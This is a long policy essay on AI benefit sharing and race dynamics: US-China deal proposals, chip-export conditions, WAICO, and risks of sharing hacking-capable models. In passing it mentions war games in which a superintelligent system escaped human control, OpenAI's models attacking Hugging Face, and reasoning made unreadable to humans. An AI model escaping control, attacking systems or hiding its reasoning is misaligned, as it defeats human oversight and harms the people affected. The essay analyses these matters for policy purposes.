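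Lowering the stakes can also make the deal harder to reach. If the penalty for losing is 1 a round instead of 4, the laggard in this example would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would always refuse it because it no longer fears a race enough. This complicates the case for compensating losers. In the company race model, a promise to share the winner's gains makes everyone more careful, but here it could remove the leader's reason to share technology.

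A popular alternative to a deal is to extend the American lead over China, as *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* advises. This would give the United States more leverage and more time to manage risks. In Stafford and Trager's model, a longer lead would stop China from racing if ordinary AI advances were worth little to it. But these advances already have commercial and military uses, so China would probably keep racing even if it expected to lose. A longer lead might then make China more eager for a deal and the United States less willing to offer one.

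Either side could cheat. The laggard might do research in secret while still accepting the leader's discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that the deal can survive even if the leader cannot check for this, provided the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely or costly, since an accident would also expose the secret work. The leader might hide its discoveries, so the laggard could insist on receiving one at fixed intervals. The deal could then collapse if the leader had discovered nothing new, because the laggard could not tell whether it was holding back.

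### When helping a rival catch up reduces the danger

Sharing technology may narrow the gap instead of keeping it constant. In the company race model, a closer race is always more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a closer race between countries can increase or reduce the danger, depending on how hostile they are and how capable the laggard is.

The model covers a country's decision to deploy a risky technology. The country can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait until it knows more. In one example, the most powerful version has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, and the weaker one has a 1 percent chance. If a laggard's best technology also has a 3 percent chance of winning the race outright, and the laggard expects to lose otherwise, it will deploy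 that technology once its enmity is above about 0.79 out of 1. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, with a 13 percent chance of winning and only a 1 percent chance of disaster.

Helping a hostile and capable laggard catch up can make everyone safer. Helping one that is weak or only moderately hostile can increase the danger, because it would otherwise have held back, and catching up gives it a reason to deploy an AI system. Nobody can measure the enmity between two governments precisely enough to tell which case fits China. In the model, however, reducing enmity never increases the danger, whatever the gap between leader and laggard.

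Sharing safety research is less reliable. With enmity at 0.3 and one country ahead, the model's formulas imply that cutting the most powerful version's risk of disaster from 21 to 16 percent per attempt would raise the overall chance of disaster from about 4 to about 17 percent, because both countries would then use that version, which neither dares to use at 21 percent. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to wait to share a safety method until it can reduce the risk substantially. When enmity is high, countries may already be using the dangerous version, so even a small improvement helps.

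Both papers are preliminary drafts from 2022, and neither tests its model on data about AI. They are most useful for showing that the same offer could calm one rival and embolden another.

### Three proposals

The proposals differ in how much technology the two countries would share and how closely they would watch each other.

| | Plan A | Joint laboratory | Draft agreement on superintelligence |
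|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Nearly all AI research, but not the trained models | The laboratory's models, staff and methods | Access to permitted AI for countries that join |
| Given up | Rapid AI research by AI systems; America's lead in methods | The chance to dominate the other; America's larger share of computing power | Large training runs and some research; America's lead |
| Checks | Chip tracking, auditors, monitoring equipment and public records | No inspection scheme | Chip tracking, inspectors and intelligence gathering |

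AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a story. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task. They delay it until 2040, publish almost all AI research, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The story is a recommendation, and its authors don't expect events to go this way by default.

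The *ai 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the story, explains what the two countries would publish. Researchers everywhere could read the code and the records of experiments, and anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres. The trained models and much of the training data would stay inside the data centres. To prevent theft, the data centres would limit outgoing information to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything that left. The limit alone would be weak protection for a model of today's size, because a thief could send out a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, in under 12 days. Security would therefore depend heavily on someone noticing the theft in the public copy.

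Publishing research would reduce the reward for winning rather than compensate the loser. For example, many researchers want AI models to reason in text that people can read and check, but each company has reason to explore methods that would make the reasoning unreadable, in case a competitor gains an advantage from them. If every company could immediately see and copy such work, none would gain much by doing it. Plan A's supplement accepts that openness would also help cheats, and very roughly estimates that about two-thirds of progress in methods would leak to secret projects. Its main safeguard is to slow the development of new methods.

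Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told 80,000 Hours that the United States would give up its lead in methods but keep its lead in computing power. He calls giving up the lead in methods a serious concession to China, and thinks it is part of what might persuade China to accept the plan. But the same concession could lead Washington to reject the plan. The plan's supplement predicts that the leading AI companies and large parts of the executive branch would dislike it.

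To check compliance, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that each other's auditors could visit. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the story, reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. Kokotajlo adds that if so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the large open projects could do it in a few months, and the world would be in more danger without a deal than the sceptics suppose. This is a reason to make a deal even if cheating is possible, but it doesn't reduce the danger of cheating.

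*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes closing the gap between the two countries completely. The two governments would merge a leading laboratory from each country, perhaps OpenAI and China's DeepSeek, and put their AI investments into it. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would also divide the computing power for running the models about equally, because a country with 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies of its model.

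Goldstein and Salib prefer sharing AI to disarmament because a country that gives up AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. They argue that the owner of an AI model gives up almost nothing by sharing it, since the owner can copy it and keep using the original. In Stafford and Trager's model, however, the leader does lose something by sharing, because part of a discovery's value comes from being the only country that has it.

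Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a simple promise to share models would be hard to believe, because a country could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. They think the joint laboratory solves this as long as it remains the best in the world. But a country could take the laboratory's latest model and improve it at home. The other country would need inspections to be sure this wasn't happening, and the proposal doesn't include any.

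*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, gives priority to verification. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the upper limit, so the ban is stricter than a freeze at the current frontier. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would also restrict research on more efficient methods, because they would let a small training run produce a dangerous model.

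Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and the United States and China could each run their own checks. The two countries would also be the first members of the council in charge.

Sharing plays a small part in this agreement. Other countries might receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could face sanctions if they refused to join. China would gain an end to the American lead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their proposal, along with the benefits of AI that the world would go without. They think an American pause without China would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both would last perhaps a couple of years if the two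 countries didn't enforce it on everyone else.

None of the three deals exactly matches the trade in Stafford and Trager's model, in which the laggard stops and the leader continues. Plan A comes closest to using the model's central idea, because if the United States broke the deal, China would know the latest methods and could resume racing, though with fewer chips.

### Promises after a decisive advantage

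A country with a decisive advantage could defeat or coerce any opponent, so nobody could prevent it from stopping payments, cutting off access and ignoring every court. Stafford and Trager's model doesn't cover this, because neither country makes any decisions after the breakthrough. The model shows how a leader could be held to its promises during the race, but not whether a winner would share anything afterwards.

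One remedy is to proceed in steps, as the ozone fund did when it paid India in instalments. This wouldn't restrain a country on the verge of a decisive advantage, since it could keep to the schedule until it no longer needed to. Steps are more useful if they apply to the technology itself. Under Plan A, both countries would raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities, then stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Neither country should get far enough ahead to break its promises safely, as long as the auditors can detect one that exceeds the ceiling.

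The countries could also put something valuable in escrow, where a third party holds it until both sides have met their obligations. Money would be a poor choice, because a country that dominated the world could take it back. Plan A proposes a similar arrangement for chips. Each country's new chips would need regular codes from the other country to keep working. The countries might also build new data centres near each other's borders, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that either side could seize or disable the other's without attacking its home territory. Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

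Destroying chips if the deal collapses is meant to return both countries to where they were before it. Without this safeguard, a breakdown could be worse than having no deal, because the countries would have built far more computing power in the meantime. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Even after destroying the chips, both countries would still have several years of published research, so they would restart the race with better methods than they had in 2029.

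*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that each country would put its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. A country that depended less on AI chips than the other might gain by destroying both sides' supplies, even if neither had broken the agreement. The critique also points out that radar can detect a nuclear attack, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that valuable data centres in vulnerable places could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. He also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo replies to this kind of concern that other countries could host the data centres if those two didn't want them.

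Sharing power before anyone wins looks more promising than asking the winner to share it later. If both countries already have the best models and enough chips to run them, neither has to rely on the other's generosity. The joint laboratory is the clearest example, since it would give each country its own version of the model and about half the computing power. However, the two countries would have to agree on how to use their joint control.

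Plan A shows how hard that could be. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American ones want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China gives way. The critique says that a real agreement would need a procedure for settling such disputes, and that it is doubtful the two governments could find one they both accepted. They could deadlock if only they vote, and either might refuse to sign if other countries have the deciding vote. One Plan A author replied that openness and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle each case as it arose. That may be true, but a government would have little idea what it was agreeing to.

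Power sharing between the United States and China could also leave everyone else worse off, because a deal that stops the two countries from dominating each other might still let them dominate the rest of the world together. A commenter on the critique argued that the governments and companies in charge of any such plan would have reason to keep the power for themselves. Plan A tries to prevent this by publishing research and letting companies in many countries catch up, but the two governments could drop those parts and keep the rest.

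Alexander describes a final safeguard for around 2040, in which AI systems would have final authority over nuclear weapons so that no leader could use the weapons to seize power. Human governments would continue to decide ordinary policy. This safeguard could make a promise credible even after one country became much stronger, but only if everyone had good evidence that the systems would do what they were built to do. It can't protect the countries while they are still trying to make AI trustworthy.

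### How close the two governments are to a deal

As of December 2026, no treaty between the United States and China limits how either develops advanced AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the technology's risks but announced no joint commitments. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful, but it didn't require either country to share technology, limit training or admit inspectors.

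The people proposing larger deals acknowledge that the odds are poor. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. Plan A gives its proposal, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo suspects that China's leaders don't take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously and believe that their position will improve with time. He thinks the United States is more likely to recognise the danger but also more likely to refuse a deal, because it is ahead.

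The critique of Plan A expresses less confidence that China will feel the need for a deal. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and notes that China leads in many other areas, including batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. One of the plan's authors accepts that the argument for Chinese interest would be much weaker if China caught up, but says that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. This is a version of the Goldilocks problem, because both governments need to be worried at the same time, and good news for one tends to make it less interested in a deal.

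A shared scare might change both governments' minds. Kokotajlo says his group has run about 100 war games, and that in a number of them the United States and China agreed to shut down AI development. They usually did so too late, after a superintelligent system had escaped human control. War games reflect the assumptions of the people who design and play them, so they are weak evidence about what real governments would do.

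The governments would also need a way to check compliance with a deal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that they could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to analyse sensitive records without revealing them. Checking small AI devices in weapons would be much harder politically. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of hardware for Plan A at under $10 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the data centres. The lack of preparation is therefore a bigger obstacle than the price.

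Smuggled chips could spoil an agreement that both governments wanted. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and some get through illegally. If the Chinese government doesn't know where they all went, it can't prove that nobody is using them for a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the restrictions properly or repealing them.

He has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies before it approaches China. It could require them to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training. He tentatively estimates that this might slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. He thinks China's companies would slow down too, because they copy so many American ideas. If he is right, the United States could ease the race without giving China anything. Otherwise, it would lose some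 of its lead without getting any promise in return.

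## Offers of AI to countries without frontier developers

A deal between the United States and China would leave out most of the world. Several researchers have proposed that other countries accept common safety rules in exchange for a share of AI's benefits, including access to advanced chips. The American and Chinese governments already offer AI technology abroad, but have so far asked for very little on safety in return.

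### Chips in return for safety rules

*Chips for Peace*, by O'Keefe, a co-author of the Windfall Clause, proposes that member countries make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home, using common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. The members that gain most from AI would pay for programmes to spread its benefits, especially to poorer members. All members would keep high-risk models, and the chips and cloud computing needed to build them, away from non-members.

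The three parts depend on one another. The benefits compensate countries for the burden of the rules, and the restrictions stop outsiders from using laxer rules to attract developers. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, which each country could regulate as it liked. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the most advanced chips and software.

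This threat is plausible because few companies make the hardware. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59.

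Belfield proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that countries met them, and help countries get access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. These chips make up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so the restriction wouldn't affect phones or ordinary computers. Stockpiling would gain a country little, because its chips would fall behind within a few years. A country that lost access could get it back by complying.

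*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Governments could ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries specialised hardware. They might have to do both to be certified themselves. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certification, which gives it a selfish reason to enforce the rules.

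The ozone treaty used a similar threat against products containing CFCs. Such a ban would be harder to apply to AI, because a customs laboratory can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can't tell which AI model helped design a shirt.

### What one country would gain and give up

Indonesia has about 280 million people and no frontier developer. Under O'Keefe's plan, it could choose from benefits such as cheaper use of leading models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design these benefits from the start, partly because many poorer countries think the International Atomic Energy Agency's programmes have fallen short. Under Belfield's plan, Indonesia could also buy advanced chips in bulk.

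In return, Indonesia would have to pass and enforce a law on frontier AI, monitor its largest data centres, and let outsiders check its work. The law would be a small burden at first, because Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny is a training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, far beyond what Indonesian developers have attempted. Membership could be a much greater burden if China stayed out, because Indonesia might have to turn away goods from its largest trading partner under the import ban that Trager and colleagues describe.

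If Indonesia refused to join, it would lose the chips and the subsidised models, and perhaps some export markets. How much this mattered would depend on what it could get elsewhere. Suppose the package is worth 10 a year to Indonesia and the rules cost it 3, so it gains 7 by joining. If Chinese suppliers offer a substitute worth 5 with no conditions, Indonesia still does better by joining. If their substitute is worth 8, it will refuse unless the members improve their offer or impose a trade penalty that costs it more than 1. The members can therefore ask only for safety rules that cost Indonesia no more than the difference in value between the two offers, however valuable AI is.

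The threat to withhold chips works best on countries that are building large data centres. It would matter less to a country such as Ethiopia, which buys few chips. Belfield expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their imports, and that critics would call the agreement unfair for allowing some countries a dangerous capability and denying it to others. Poorer countries would need money or access to models to make joining worthwhile, and O'Keefe warns that arms control agreements have long struggled to raise enough money.

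### The American export programme

The United States has begun a programme to sell complete AI systems abroad. According to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the programme is meant to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications.

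The programme received 78 applications by its June deadline. David Fogel, a Commerce Department official quoted in IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), said this was three times as many as the department had expected. In November, the department chose the first 33 groups, led by 19 companies. By then it had renamed the programme American SI Exports, because the US government now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

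American officials will present foreign buyers with a "menu" of the chosen packages (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The companies also get faster reviews of their export licences and referrals for federal financing. But the call for proposals sets aside no money, and being chosen doesn't guarantee a loan or a licence. Being chosen isn't an export contract either (IANS, 2026, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*). A second route, for companies pursuing a single deal, opened on 30 November.

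So far, the programme has mainly produced a list of approved sellers. Foreign customers will still have to pay. Cheap federal loans could turn some of these sales into benefit sharing, but otherwise they are ordinary trade with diplomatic support. Before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If so, the United States can't expect much in return for them.

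Most of the conditions apply to the sellers. American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value, and Americans must normally own at least 51 percent of the company behind the model. Chinese companies can't join a group or work for it as subcontractors. When officials choose among proposals, they consider the programme's requirements and policy goals, cybersecurity, and national security, which includes checking who will use the technology and for what. None of the criteria requires a company to test its model for dangerous capabilities, or a buyer's government to adopt safety rules.

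### Chips for Qatar and licences for Indonesia

The United States also negotiates directly with governments over chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), published on 23 November, announces an agreement to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar by the end of 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for American companies' data centres in Qatar. The chips are worth tens of billions of dollars. Qatar is one of the world's richest countries, and it had already agreed to an economic partnership that includes investment in the United States.

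The deal sets rules for physical and remote access to the chips and requires checks on customers. These conditions improve safety somewhat by making it harder to steal a model or rent computing power for an attack. But the announcement doesn't mention any duty to test models trained in Qatar. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 in training, QAI's share could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Qatar could therefore host the kind of training run that Belfield wants regulators to assess beforehand.

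Four days before the Qatar announcement, a new rule made it harder for some other countries to buy the same technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an above-normal risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if they report what they do. Data centre owners anywhere now need a licence for advanced chips that will supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

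A government that tolerates evasion could face restrictions on its exports to the United States or tighter controls on the chips it buys. Belfield and Trager et al. both propose similar penalties for countries that reject safety rules, but here the United States is using them to keep computing power away from China.

The bureau's reasons include the danger that China could use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The rule is therefore a measure against proliferation, but it is narrow, because Indonesia could comply fully and still let a company on its territory release a dangerous model without testing it.

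The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule determined which countries could import advanced chips, how many they could have, and how they had to protect them, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. It was meant partly to give the United States leverage in agreements with other countries (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*). The United States never enforced the rule, but it was the closest the government has come to a worldwide system for attaching conditions to chips, although the conditions mainly concerned security.

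Case-by-case deals give the US government more freedom but make it harder for buyers to know what they must do to keep access. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States is moving towards a worldwide licensing system in which a country may need White House approval to train its own frontier models. China competes for the same customers, so the commentary may be biased, but a government reading the November rule could reasonably share its concern.

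### China's training places and new organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. Its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). WAICO is outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

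The organisation's stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes general commitments to cooperation and shared benefit but mentions no duty to test models or admit inspectors. France's national AI commission had earlier suggested a body with almost the same name that would write binding standards and rules for auditing AI systems. The commission also proposed a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

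At the conference that followed the signing, China's president, Xi Jinping, pledged to offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, and to let 30 countries use MAZU, China's AI system for warning of dangerous weather (Beijing Review, *Fair access and shared benefits*, 2026). If China shared the places equally among the roughly 130 developing countries in the Group of 77, each would get seven or eight a year. Sharing a weather-warning system could save lives, and it carries far less risk than sharing a general-purpose model.

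China announced no safety conditions for either benefit, and neither seems to need many. Learning to use MAZU, for example, doesn't give a forecaster the means to build a frontier model. The pledges are too small to persuade a government to accept rules it dislikes, but they may still win goodwill, particularly from countries that have had little say in how others govern AI.

Chinese companies' offers may matter more than these pledges. According to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), Huawei and Alibaba market "AI in a box" packages of chips, cloud services and trained models to buyers without much technical expertise. A government that rejects American terms may be able to buy one of these instead, though it probably still couldn't get the best American systems.

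### What governments asked for in 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026, and a scientific panel to assess evidence about AI. Both are open to the concerns of countries without an AI industry, but neither can bind governments or AI companies. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries acquire skills, data and affordable computing power; the chips in the Qatar deal are worth several times that amount.

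The New Delhi summit focused on spreading AI's benefits, and both the United States and China endorsed its non-binding declaration. But the American delegation rejected global governance of AI. In Shanghai, Xi called for shared prosperity and common security. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres told the conference there that "Every nation needs a seat at the table".

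When leaders met at the General Assembly in September, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, many of the requests were about controlling AI. The scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led 22 countries in adopting a declaration that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council they wanted international cooperation and common standards for testing models. President Trump again rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

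Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. He welcomed the calls for pacing and for help to poorer countries, but wanted governments to act on their own. He urged every country to license AI developers and to keep out of its market any company that couldn't meet basic safety requirements. Like Love's proposal for vaccines, this relies on governments' power to grant or refuse permission to sell.

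*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks and donors help pay for computing power used by institutions in poorer countries. Independent reviewers would decide who qualifies, giving priority to projects that serve the public. This would put a condition on how recipients use the computing power, and donors could add safety requirements to the same review.

These are the main offers as of December 2026:

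| Offer | What recipients could get | Stage reached | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export programme | AI packages to buy, possibly with federal loans | 33 groups of sellers chosen | American ownership and content, cybersecurity, no Chinese companies |
| American deal with Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips to buy | Agreed; runs through 2028 | Secure access to chips, checks on customers |
| Chinese training and weather warnings | 5,000 places; MAZU for 30 countries | Pledged in July | None announced |
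| WAICO | Membership of a new organisation | 29 countries signed | General aims, including safe AI |
| Proposed UN fund | Part of a $3 billion target | Call for voluntary contributions | Intended for developing countries |

### Safety cooperation or allies

The American offers are meant mainly to win customers and allies. According to the American think tank IFP, the export programme is meant to bring partners into an American-led AI ecosystem and counter China's technological influence. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, argues that the programme should make other countries dependent on American technology for the long term, and that only a few years remain to do this. China's aims are less explicit, but a new organisation based in Shanghai gives it an advantage in shaping international rules.

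A country's dependence on its AI supplier could help safety later. If Qatar builds its AI industry around American chips, the United States could require testing before selling it the next generation. Adding safety conditions to an existing relationship may be easier than persuading a country to accept them before it has received anything.

A government that fears the United States will add new conditions to its AI package has reason to keep a Chinese supplier available, especially if the United States might use its leverage for trade disputes as well as safety. The United States is also trying to outsell China, in what Fogel called "a race America has to win". This gives it less reason to add a safety condition, because each new demand makes its package less attractive.

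The American conditions contribute something to safety. Secure data centres are harder to steal from, and customer records could help investigators trace an attack. If the United States later joined a safety agreement, it would already have some of the systems needed for inspections. But the conditions mostly protect American technology from China and thieves, and don't commit recipients to safety standards that would reduce accidents with models their own companies train.

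There is no evidence yet that a country has turned to China to avoid an American safety condition, since the American offers contain few such conditions. Countries are instead avoiding the demand that they choose a side. Indonesia and Brazil both joined WAICO, China's organisation, in July, and both now need American licences for advanced chips. The bureau's stated reason for the licences is diversion, not membership of WAICO. Still, both governments have access to Chinese programmes, and American companies continue to build data centres in both countries.

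The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) predicted that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya would mostly ignore American complaints about their ties with China unless the United States offered them something tangible. The same reasoning applies to safety rules. A government that wants better hospitals or crop yields will probably compare how much each supplier can help with them. It might accept a safety rule as part of a better offer, but has no reason to if the offer is worse.

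O'Keefe foresaw in 2024 that China might offer technology with fewer conditions, and concluded that the benefits in *Chips for Peace* would have to be ambitious. But relying on generous benefits alone could become expensive. In the Indonesian example, members would have to offer more for the same safety rules each time the Chinese substitute improved. This competition would be good for Indonesia and for fairness, since both sides would increase their offers, but it would be good for safety only if at least one side kept its conditions while offering more.

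The rival suppliers could solve this more cheaply by setting the same minimum conditions. Gibbons found that the nuclear treaty attracted more members once most major suppliers had made joining a condition of sale. The United States and China could likewise require every buyer of large numbers of advanced chips to report big training runs and test the resulting models for a short list of dangers. The two countries would still compete on price and quality, but a buyer couldn't avoid the tests by switching suppliers.

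They wouldn't need a worldwide organisation to do this, which might make the arrangement easier to accept for an American government that rejects one. Each could write the conditions into its own export licences, as the United States did in November with its rules on Chinese access. But either could win customers by quietly ignoring the tests, and nuclear suppliers often let their strategic interests decide whom to help. Each side would therefore need a way to check the other's sales. The shared list would also have to cover models that buyers can download for free, which export licences for chips don't control.

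## Sharing access to AI models with dangerous capabilities

Open weights are the hardest case for benefit sharing, because chip export licences don't cover them and nobody can recall them once they are published. A model that helps a hospital protect its records may also help a criminal steal them, but countries without such a model also need to protect their hospitals. In 2026 a Chinese company published a model that is good at hacking, which made it available to criminals as well as defenders. An American company let only selected organisations use a model with similar abilities, so others couldn't use it to defend themselves.

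### Defenders and attackers use the same skill

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had no plans to release Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose model, to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic attributes this ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning.

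Such a skill is harder to split into safe and dangerous parts than nuclear technology. Maintainers can use a list of a program's flaws to repair it, but attackers can use the same list to break in.

Attackers also have less to do than defenders. A maintainer has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and persuade everyone to install it, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this work as the new bottleneck in security. Suppose an attacker and a maintainer find the same flaw on the same day. If the maintainer publishes a fix two weeks later and a hospital installs it two months after that, the attacker has had about ten weeks to break in. A hospital without security staff might never install the fix, so giving everyone the same tool could leave the countries with the fewest engineers worse off.

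The danger also grows with the number of users. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of misusing the model or letting a criminal in. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 2 percent. With 100,000, an incident is close to certain. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If the provider monitors access, it can spot misuse and cut off the user, which it can't do when people run open weights themselves.

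### Openness and the leader's margin for safety

Sharing can also bring more competitors to the front of the race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped devise the race model, examined this problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which considers openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects most of this openness to do good in the short term, because more people can use and improve the technology. But as advanced AI gets close, openness about code and science could let followers copy each advance and reduce the leader's lead.

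For example, a leader that is 12 months ahead can spend eight months on testing and still finish first. If its rivals can read its research and close the gap to three months, the leader has to skip most of that testing or lose. Bostrom worries that winning could become incompatible with any safety method that takes time.

Bostrom also sees an advantage in openness, which makes it harder for one group to monopolise the technology. His overall judgement depends partly on whose interests count. Faster progress matters a great deal to people alive today, many of whom will die before the technology can help them if it develops slowly. If future generations count equally, avoiding a catastrophe matters more than developing the technology sooner. He thinks openness about safety measures and goals is probably good on either view, though in one case in Stafford and colleagues' model, sharing a safety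 method leads both sides to take more risks.

Published research is of little use to a developer without enough computing power to apply it. Open research and large chip exports together could therefore create more competitors than either would alone. Open weights save a newcomer even more work than published research does, because the newcomer can build on a finished model instead of training its own.

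### What each form of sharing spreads

Forms of sharing differ in how much control the giver keeps and how much independence the recipient gains.

| Form | What it spreads | Can the giver watch its use? | Can the giver withdraw it? | Recipient's independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Power to buy things, including chips | Only by auditing the spending | Future payments only | High, if sellers are willing |
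| Finished products, such as medicines | The product | Seldom, and rarely needs to | No | Low |
| Narrow models, such as a crop-disease app | One skill | Only on its own servers | Only on its own servers | High for that one task if the recipient has the files |
| Older general models | Skills the leaders had months ago | Only on its own servers | Only on its own servers | Moderate if the recipient has the files |
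| Monitored access to the latest model | The model's answers | Yes | Yes, at once | Low |
| Computing power | The means to train and run models | Partly, through customer checks and inspections | Yes if rented, hardly if sold | Low if rented, high if sold |
| Open weights | The whole model | No | No | High, with enough chips to run it |

Recipients gain independence mostly from kinds of sharing in which the giver loses control. Dennis and colleagues point out that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones. They recommend starting immediately with low-risk options, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals.

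A narrow model is safe only if its one skill is safe, so a model that does only biology could be more dangerous than a general chatbot.

Sharing older models is a promising compromise, because the danger of sharing a model depends on what people can already download. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at offensive hacking. A company that offered monitored access to a model more than seven months old would therefore give attackers little hacking skill they couldn't get elsewhere. A school or clinic would lose little by waiting seven months, but people defending computer networks would lose time in which they could have been ahead of attackers.

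### Kimi K3.1 Pro before and after the cuts

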